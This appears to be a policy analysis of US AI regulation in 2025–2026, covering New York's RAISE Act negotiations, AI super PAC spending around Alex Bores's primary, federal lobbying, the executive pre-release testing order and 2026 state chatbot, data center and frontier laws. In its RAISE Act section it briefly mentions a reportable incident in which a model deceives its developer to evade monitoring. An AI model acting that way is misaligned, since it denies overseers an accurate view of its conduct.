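When lobbying is no burden, the agency proposes twice what it wants and ends up with exactly what it wanted. A researcher comparing the proposal with the final rule would see a huge concession. When lobbying is very burdensome, the agency proposes nothing, so the industry doesn't need to lobby and the researcher would see no influence. Real agencies can't always exaggerate their proposals this way, because Congress limits what they may do. But the example shows why a sparse record of comments doesn't prove that an industry had little effect, particularly when an agency is short of staff and wants to avoid a long fight.

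AI could increase the burden by making comments almost effortless to write. In the clearest test, which predates today's models, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal through a federal website in 2019. They made up more than half of the comments the proposal received. In a survey, people could tell the computer's comments from human ones only about as well as by guessing. The experiment showed that flooding a comment period this way was possible, but did not measure how often anyone does it. If such comments only repeat an opinion, agencies can probably ignore them as they do form letters. Comments that each raise a different technical objection would be harder to handle, because in a rulemaking staff would have to decide which ones need an answer. Caputo hopes that agencies will use AI themselves to sort through large numbers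 of comments, which might offset some of the extra work.

### The executive acts alone in June 2026

The federal government took its most important action on frontier models in 2026 unrestrained by any of this procedure. In June, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the combination as a licensing system in practice.

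Three years after Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, the executive branch had something similar without using any floor time. Congress had, in a sense, already spent that time in 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act. The act exempts export-control decisions from the notice-and-comment process and from most of the usual court review, so the Commerce Department did not have to publish a proposal or answer objections.

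This did relieve the legislative bottleneck on one urgent question, whether the government could see or stop a powerful model before its public release. There are good reasons to handle some of that quickly and in private. A public comment period on a model's ability to break into computer networks could last longer than the danger and might tell attackers what to look for.

Executive action did much less for questions that need lasting rules. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop. Agencies cannot make all of these rules on their own, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize major policy choices. Caputo also notes that the administration has been cutting the expert staff that agencies rely on.

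The change also reduced the number of independent decision-makers a campaign has to persuade. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. In the AI Action Plan, the White House had already called on one such agency, the Federal Communications Commission, to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Commissioners now have more reason to share the president's priorities. Campaigns may get results from several agencies at once by persuading the White House, but they have fewer alternatives if they fail.

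Groll and O'Halloran cite research showing that interest groups choose where to lobby according to who holds the authority, so companies and safety groups can be expected to direct more of their effort at the White House and the Commerce Department. This favors people with personal access to a few officials. It doesn't always favor industry, since Anthropic temporarily lost two products, and the early access described in the order is close to what the safety campaign wants. Bannon and his fellow signers had sent Trump their letter on pre-release testing only the month before. The letter may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove influence, and neither do the matches between company comments and the AI Action Plan.

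Anyone can download the 10,068 comments on that plan and debate which commenters influenced the White House. There is no comparable record for the testing framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still withholding details in early November, so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to or who else had asked to give input.

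## New York's RAISE Act and the AI campaign money of 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Congress was still considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, on condition that legislators replace nearly all of its text. By then Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill and was one of its two main sponsors, was running for Congress, and a political group funded by AI investors had promised to defeat him. After losing the vote, the bill's opponents could still bargain with the governor and campaign against Bores as a warning to other legislators.

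### Six months on the governor's desk

The bill went further than California's SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing it. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some companies gave substantive comments, while certain California venture capital groups declined to negotiate the text and later paid to defeat it.

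Those groups lobbied the legislature and lost, then turned to Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). By early October, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other state bills. Some of the ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July, a month after the legislature voted.

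Such long waits are possible because legislative leaders in Albany, by custom, usually hold a bill until the governor's office asks for it, though the legislature can send it at any time. The wait is often longer for controversial bills that aren't part of the governor's agenda, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025).

The governor can also demand a chapter amendment, a second bill that legislators agree to pass in exchange for a signature on the first. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the governor, the leaders of both chambers, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate these in private. The agreement seems to be informal, but Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, knew of no case of anyone breaking one. In 2025 Hochul vetoed or amended 228 of the 856 bills that passed,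 according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). Legislators don't override vetoes, even of bills they passed unanimously.

On December 9, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with the whole text crossed out. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul proposed replacing it with SB 53, almost word for word. The two sides had ten days to agree. Hochul at first treated her proposal as a best offer, which the sponsors could not accept, but legislative leaders eventually won some changes. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 and the agreed replacement on March 27, 2026.

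The left column below describes the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the right column describes the replacement bill, S. 8828, as the Senate published it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
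| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What counts as an incident | Critical harm, or events such as theft of a model that clearly show a greater risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
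| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but far fewer events now trigger it. Hochul's first offer had allowed companies 15 days to report most incidents, as SB 53 does, so the shorter deadline looked like the sponsors' biggest success. The June text would have required a report when thieves copied a model, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the theft was clear evidence of increased risk. Under the final text, theft counts only if it results in death or injury. The one important exception, which companies must report even if nobody is hurt, is a model that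 deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The change from spending to revenue also lets some companies avoid most of the law, because a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but under the final text only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

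In return, the sponsors got an office with power to write rules, including rules requiring companies to report or publish more. California's law has nothing comparable. The office could restore some of what the sponsors lost without another bill, though the governor controls the department it belongs to. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes Bores as saying that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." The trade group Tech:NYC was also pleased, and welcomed the alignment with California (Tech:NYC, 2025).

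### Who gains from the wait

In June, opponents needed to win over a majority in at least one chamber of the 213-member legislature, but by December they needed only to persuade Governor Hochul and her staff. That change greatly helps groups that can get a meeting with the governor. It does little for groups that rely on having many supporters, because those supporters can't attend the talks or read the proposed text. Transformer reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill in polling, but Hochul still crossed out the entire bill.

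The venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul, according to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. Supporters of the bill had held fundraisers for her too. Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to get as much as possible from both sides. These anonymous sources were guessing at her motives, and she had other reasons to prefer California's text. Companies would find it easier to follow two similar laws than two different ones, and President Trump had signed his order against burdensome state AI laws during the negotiations.

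The delay also gave Hochul a text to copy, because California's SB 53 did not become law until the end of September. If she had been required to act in July, she would have had to sign the bill, veto it or draft her own changes without the example of a law that another large Democratic state had just adopted and several AI companies had accepted.

New York's procedure had some advantages for the sponsors. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener had to start again with a new bill and another year of committee hearings. Bores and his Senate cosponsor, Andrew Gounardes, got a weaker law, but they did not have to start over and they took part in the rewrite. A veto would also have brought Hochul bad headlines, so she had some reason to compromise.

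### The campaign against Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 23, 2026 primary would in practice choose Nadler's successor.

Bores's main opponent outside the race was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single national AI standard overriding state laws. One of its affiliates released the first advertisement against him in the same week that Hochul crossed out his bill. According to Dayen, the advertisement accused Bores of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation." Later advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This was an odd choice, since Palantir co-founder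 Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors, but it makes more sense as an appeal to Manhattan Democrats, who were more likely to be angry about immigration raids than about frontier model regulation.

The network did the same elsewhere. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-funded groups ran advertisements in Texas primaries that didn't mention AI.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives a higher figure, nearly $19 million from three AI-focused PACs that supported him. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* cites an estimate that the race was the second most expensive House primary on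 record.

Bores lost to Assemblymember Micah Lasher by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Leading the Future spent $8 million on attacks against Bores, but his AI supporters outspent it by more than two to one. Lasher was Nadler's choice for the seat and had help from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, which NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* says spent $10 million. In a race decided by about four points, the attacks, Nadler's support, or Bloomberg's money might each have made the difference.

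Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted a congressman who opposed AI regulation, its spending achieved very little.

### A warning to others, or free publicity

The campaign makes more sense if its main audience was other politicians. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, told NPR before the primary that one junior member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI regulation. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she says a major aim of these super PACs is "sending a message to other candidates." A state legislator who sees what happened to Bores may sponsor a politically safer bill instead.

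Such a threat costs little if it works, because the group doesn't have to carry it out again. But other legislators have to believe they could be next. At $8.1 million a target, even $75 million would pay for only nine campaigns, and state legislators proposed more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. Bores was also unusually exposed because he was leaving a safe seat for a crowded primary. A legislator who plans to stay in the same seat has much less to fear, though those most likely to write ambitious bills may also be the most likely to seek higher office.

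The money spent defending Bores weakens the warning further. An ambitious legislator might conclude that writing a frontier AI bill attracts $8 million in spending against them and $19 million in support. Whether that would scare them off depends on if similar support would come again, and Bores lost despite having it.

The heavy spending against Bores also raised his profile and turned the primary into national news, the Arizona Capitol Times reported. Bores said afterwards that the result had shown that AI, once seen as a "minor or latent issue," was "at the forefront." Before the primary, he had complained that the spending would deter other lawmakers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Each claim suited him when he made it, but both could be true, because reporters and voters can become more interested in AI while politicians become more nervous about it.

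The publicity came too late to affect the RAISE Act. Only the first advertisements ran while Hochul was negotiating, and she had signed the final text almost three months before the primary. Voters also could not learn what the law does from advertisements about immigration. The attention did not make AI a leading concern for voters generally, who ranked it 29th of 39 issues in figures Fortune (2026) reported just after the primary.

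Neither theory has been properly tested. Deterrence would result in bills that nobody introduced, and a legislator who drops an idea out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation. Useful evidence would include cosponsors withdrawing after a super PAC's threat, or former legislators describing why they held back. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that politicians are hurrying to avoid the issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that Bores's defeat was not a sign that candidates would abandon AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had sponsored an AI transparency bill, won a primary the same night.

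### Pledged, raised and spent

Figures for AI campaign money vary widely because they measure different things. Donors may promise a sum long before they pay it, a super PAC may hold money for months before spending it, and some affiliated nonprofits don't report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

| | Announced | Recorded contributions | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; more than $140 million with affiliates by April 2026 | $75.1 million by July 2026 | $23.5 million by June, then about $10 million on the general election |
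| Public First | $20 million from Anthropic to a related nonprofit, February 2026 | $23.3 million to two affiliated super PACs by July 2026 | About $15 million on Bores alone |
| All AI super PACs | | | More than $50 million by late June; $79 million by November |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the $140 million figure, which Leading the Future had announced. That is almost twice the $75.1 million that White's database, Tech Influence Watch, had recorded for the main super PAC three months later. Money held by affiliates probably explains much of the gap. The network had spent $23.5 million by June, according to a tally by the research group OpenSecrets in KERA News (2026). A headline that presents the $140 million as election spending therefore overstates that spending several times over.

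The Public First figures, by contrast, may count some dollars twice. Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, which can pass money on to the network's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican one, Defending Our Values. Adding Anthropic's gift to those groups' receipts could therefore overstate the network's funds.

Leading the Future raised much more than its pro-safety opponents but spent less in the first half of the year. Fortune reported in June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million. About two thirds of the pro-safety money went to Bores, who lost his race. The head of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had asked Hochul to veto RAISE, told Fortune that the safety side wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

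The AI industry funded both sides. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First's best-known backer is Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, which said its money was for a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards."

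Anthropic may well believe in those safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in them, because rules like SB 53's require rivals to do what Anthropic says it already does. Safety groups gained a donor large enough to match the venture capitalists, but they now rely on a company that their proposals would regulate. If their priorities diverge from Anthropic's, for example over export controls or the speed of data-center construction, the groups may struggle to raise as much money for the issues Anthropic cares less about.

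### Lobbying in Washington

The two companies also increased their federal lobbying, though from almost nothing. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from PowerMap (2026), which cites Senate filings.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | Less than $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

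Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that Anthropic also outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, up from $640,000, while it was trying to persuade the government to let it sell advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

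Federal filings, like California's, don't show how much a company spent on each subject. The subjects in Anthropic's second-quarter filing included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $2 million was for frontier safety rules.

Broader counts have similar limits. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on AI issues, including data centers and self-driving vehicles. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

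Bloomberg Government tracks what clients pay lobbying firms for AI work. Its *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the 2025 total at almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, then reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million in early 2025, more than the supposed record at the end of that year, so the two reports evidently used different methods. Both show strong growth, but part of the jump from $37 million to $53 million is an artifact of that difference.

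Lobbying still costs less than election campaigning. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $5.7 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, less than Leading the Future spent trying to keep one state legislator out of Congress.

### What a winning record is worth

By the summer, both networks had high win rates. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu counted 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed. Of the 26 whose primaries were over, 25 had won. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. The two groups want opposite policies, yet both won more than 90 percent of the time, which is reason enough to doubt that the percentages measure influence.

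The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, shows most clearly how such records arise. It told an industry newsletter after the November election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which uses slightly different totals, separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If favorites win 97 percent of the time and competitive races are coin flips, a group whose money changed nothing would still expect to win about 81 of those 92 races, or 88 percent.

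Backing likely winners can still help a campaign. White describes it as a way to reward loyal members and improve a PAC's record, and a grateful committee chair can be more useful than a new member who barely won. Some safe seats also have competitive primaries. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, paid for nearly half of all advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, who won a crowded Republican primary in Texas. The winner of such a primary is very likely to go to Congress, so money spent there could decide who holds the seat. But Fox News reported that two of the three Republicans whom Leading the Future's network was helping in another set of primaries already had Trump's endorsement.

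The general election went badly for the network. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million, their most on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Stan cites a tally in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost the closest races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses for the crypto and AI industries combined in the first twelve competitive races called.

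These losses are weak evidence too. Republicans without AI money also lost that night, and some of the funded candidates might have done even worse without the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centers, which would have hurt candidates associated with the industry whether or not its super PACs advertised for them. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing similar candidates in similar districts who did and did not receive it, and 68 House and Senate seats in one unusual year don't provide many such pairs.

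A group's reputation, though, may matter more for deterrence than its true effect. Fairshake took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and White writes that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress came from members' fear of them. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won. Leading the Future never had a victory like Fairshake's in 2024. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

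## State sessions in 2026: chatbots and data centers ahead of frontier AI

While super PACs fought over Alex Bores's primary in the first half of 2026, most state legislators interested in AI were working on other subjects. They passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations with their users, and on data centers' use of electricity and water. Only Illinois joined California and New York in broadly regulating frontier models. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, wrote that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols," which implies that they crowd out other subjects. Their evidence was that legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills. This shows that chatbots were a popular subject, but not that they drew attention away from others.

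### More bills, more laws and a lower success rate

Counts of state AI laws vary by source. For 2025, MultiState reports 144, Stanford HAI 150 and New York University's Center on Technology Policy 159. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and some budget items in its definition. NYU counts data center laws separately. Its mid-year figures come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026).

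| Tracker, subject and period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, AI, 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState, AI, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| NYU, AI, to July 1, 2025 | Not given | 121 | |
| NYU, AI, to July 1, 2026 | Not given | 109 | |
| NYU, data centers, to July 1, 2025 | Not given | 27 | |
| NYU, data centers, to July 1, 2026 | Not given | 28 | |

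By MultiState's count, legislators introduced 573 more AI bills in 2025 than in 2024 but passed only 45 more laws. The number of laws rose by 45 percent, while the share of bills that passed fell. Limited attention could have this effect, because a committee that receives twice as many AI bills can't give each one as much time. But states clearly did not hit a fixed ceiling on AI laws in 2025, and there are more ordinary reasons for the lower rate.

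A popular subject attracts many bills whose sponsors don't push them hard. MultiState says that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law on average, so the passage rate for AI bills was slightly above normal in 2024 and somewhat below it in 2025.

The mix of states also affects the share of bills that pass. *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that in 2025 New York considered 76 bills on the five most common AI topics and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) adds that New York legislators often file matching bills in both chambers, which the firm counts as two bills introduced but only one law. Because this double filing lowers the passage rate every year, it explains the fall only if New York's share of the bills grew.

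The calendar probably lowered the 2025 enactment rate as well. Most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over from 2025 into 2026. A bill still alive in one of those states at the end of 2025 counts as introduced but not enacted, just like a bill killed in committee.

Nobody can yet calculate a comparable rate for 2026. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by June. Goodwin also gave a figure of 1,500 in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) and expected a record year. Dividing NYU's 109 laws by 1,500 bills would give about 7 percent, but that would combine counts that use different definitions and leave out half the year, including nearly all of California's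 new laws. CCIA (2026) reported on December 1 that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation, but gave no totals. NYU publishes its full-year count each December.

In NYU's half-year figures, the number of AI laws fell slightly, from 121 to 109, and the number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have put some states off. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Judging by AEI's figures, Texas alone passed at least 11 AI laws in 2025, almost as many as the whole decline, though AEI and NYU may not count the same laws. Of the 21 states with no new AI law by July 1, ten were still in session, four had not held a regular session, and about seven had finished their sessions without passing one.

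### What passed and what failed

Companion chatbots were the most active subject. NYU counted more than 100 state bills on them, of which 14 had passed by July 1, compared with two in 2025. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in six of the 14 states, and Republicans controlled both in the other eight. Other trackers use different definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 bills on chatbots of all kinds. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, use a narrower definition and find twelve states with companion chatbot laws, including the two from 2025.

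Most of the new chatbot laws build on those of California and New York. Companies have to tell users that a chatbot isn't human, respond to talk of self-harm, and keep sexual content away from minors. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental controls. Oregon also lets individuals sue, which worries startups more than the disclosure rules do.

California went further on September 10, when Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). One of them, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can use a companion chatbot and requires companies to alert parents to signs of self-harm. According to *California Leads the Way With New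 Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other state requires companion-chatbot companies to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. OpenAI supported the bill. Newsom had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, the year before. Its backers responded by preparing a ballot initiative, which may have given legislators and companies a reason to settle the matter themselves.

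The number of data center laws barely rose in 2026, but their content changed. For about 15 years, states had mostly used such laws to offer tax breaks. In 2026, Republican-led and Democratic-led states alike passed laws that increased restrictions on data centers or oversight of them, which had not happened before. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) describes 30 laws that 16 states had passed by June 14, out of about 200 bills. Ten mainly protect households from higher electricity bills, ten deal with the power grid, five with water and other environmental effects, and five with tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, passed nine of the 30. Oklahoma now makes data centers that draw at least 75 megawatts pay the full cost of their electricity service, and Idaho restricts the water that some can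 use for cooling.

Bans on new data center construction did worse, with temporary bans proposed in at least 14 states but passed by only three legislatures. The governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed theirs, and attempts to override both vetoes failed. New York's legislature approved a one-year pause by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Governor Hochul instead imposed a pause on the largest facilities by executive order on July 14 (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) called it the country's first statewide moratorium.

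Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much narrower one. New York's Senate passed a bill that would have required independent audits of high-risk systems, but it had not become law by August. Virginia's governor had vetoed a high-risk AI bill in 2025, and in 2026 the state ordered a study of independent verification instead. Legislators had more success with bills on single uses of AI. They passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska passed laws on AI-driven pricing.

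Frontier models got much less legislation. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah early in the year, and only Illinois passed a full frontier law. Connecticut adopted one piece of the California and New York approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, largely copies the laws of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a "core regulatory template." Like the other two, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it uses New York's deadlines for reporting incidents. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Scott Wiener had dropped from California's SB 53.

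OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois bill. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate's AI and Social Media committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. She added that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Engine reports that OpenAI called this "reverse federalism," in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's people but 40 percent of its AI market.

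OpenAI's support made commercial sense. Congress had twice declined to override state laws, and three nearly identical state rules were the closest substitute for a single federal one. SB 315 also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI, which gives companies a small version of the preemption they had failed to get from Congress. Anthropic also supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

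TechNet, which had also opposed SB 53, still objected. On May 20 its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard for judging AI safety. The complaint is fair, since financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and AI auditors have little comparable.

The objection did not slow the bill much. Two days later, the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalties match New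 York's.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the audits will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge the risks directly, which would require another bill and more of legislators' time.

### Whether chatbots and data centers displaced other AI bills

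Illinois is evidence against the claim that chatbots pushed frontier AI aside. Legislators there passed SB 315 but let a companion-chatbot bill fail in the same session, along with several bills requiring businesses to disclose that customers are talking to an AI system, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). They also did not pass the data center rules that Pritzker wanted. On June 5 he announced a two-year pause on data center tax incentives himself, citing the legislature's inaction. SB 315 may have crowded out the other bills, but neither Dougherty nor Steptoe reports anything to suggest that it did.

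Success rates don't show much displacement either. By NYU's count, fewer than 14 percent of companion-chatbot bills had become law by July, which is about normal for state bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named eight frontier bills, and SB 315 makes nine. One of the nine, or about 11 percent, became law. With so few bills, one more or one fewer enactment would change the rate substantially, but there is no sign that frontier bills died unusually often after introduction. The big difference is that legislators introduced more than ten times as many chatbot bills as frontier bills.

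Any displacement would therefore have happened mostly before introduction, when legislators chose what to sponsor. The focus on chatbots was new. In a 2025 breakdown by the Future of Privacy Forum, chatbots accounted for 3.8 percent of state AI bills, frontier models for 2.9 percent, and high-risk automated decisions for 11.7 percent. A legislator who can carry only a few bills may well have dropped a plan to regulate frontier models or hiring software in favor of chatbots. But many sponsors of chatbot bills might never have worked on frontier AI.

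Discrimination bills had already failed everywhere in 2025, when only two states passed companion-chatbot laws, so the timing also counts against the idea that chatbots displaced them. Colorado's long struggle over cost and liability better explains why other states lost interest.

Data center laws are even less likely to explain the drop of 12 in other AI laws, because states had passed 28 of them by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. The number of data center bills did increase. North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) cites MultiState's count of 267 in all of 2025 and more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026. But most of these bills concern electricity rates, water, zoning or taxes, so they usually go to different committees from bills about AI models. They would compete with AI bills mainly for floor time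 and the governor's attention.

Some legislators combined the subjects. Connecticut's SB 5 contains both chatbot rules and the protection for frontier whistleblowers, after two broader AI bills failed there in earlier sessions. Sponsors of frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah added requirements for child protection plans. None of those four bills became law, but the additions suggest that sponsors saw the popularity of child safety as an opportunity as well as competition.

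### Other reasons for the same pattern

President Trump's December 2025 order named child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects on which federal law should not override state law. A lot of state legislation on both subjects followed. Babwah Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reassured legislators, but that both subjects would have attracted attention without the order.

There are two reasons to doubt that the order mattered most. First, Republican-led and Democratic-led states also passed laws on health insurers and AI-driven pricing, which are not among the exemptions Babwah Brennen describes. Second, the order's threat to withhold broadband money does not seem to have influenced which states passed AI laws. The states that passed them, including California, averaged $874 million in broadband funding at stake, compared with $780 million for the others. About 61 percent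 of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law by July, close to the 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. The order could still have discouraged frontier bills, since they had no exemption. The one state that passed a full frontier law in 2026 also has a Democratic governor who openly criticized Trump's approach.

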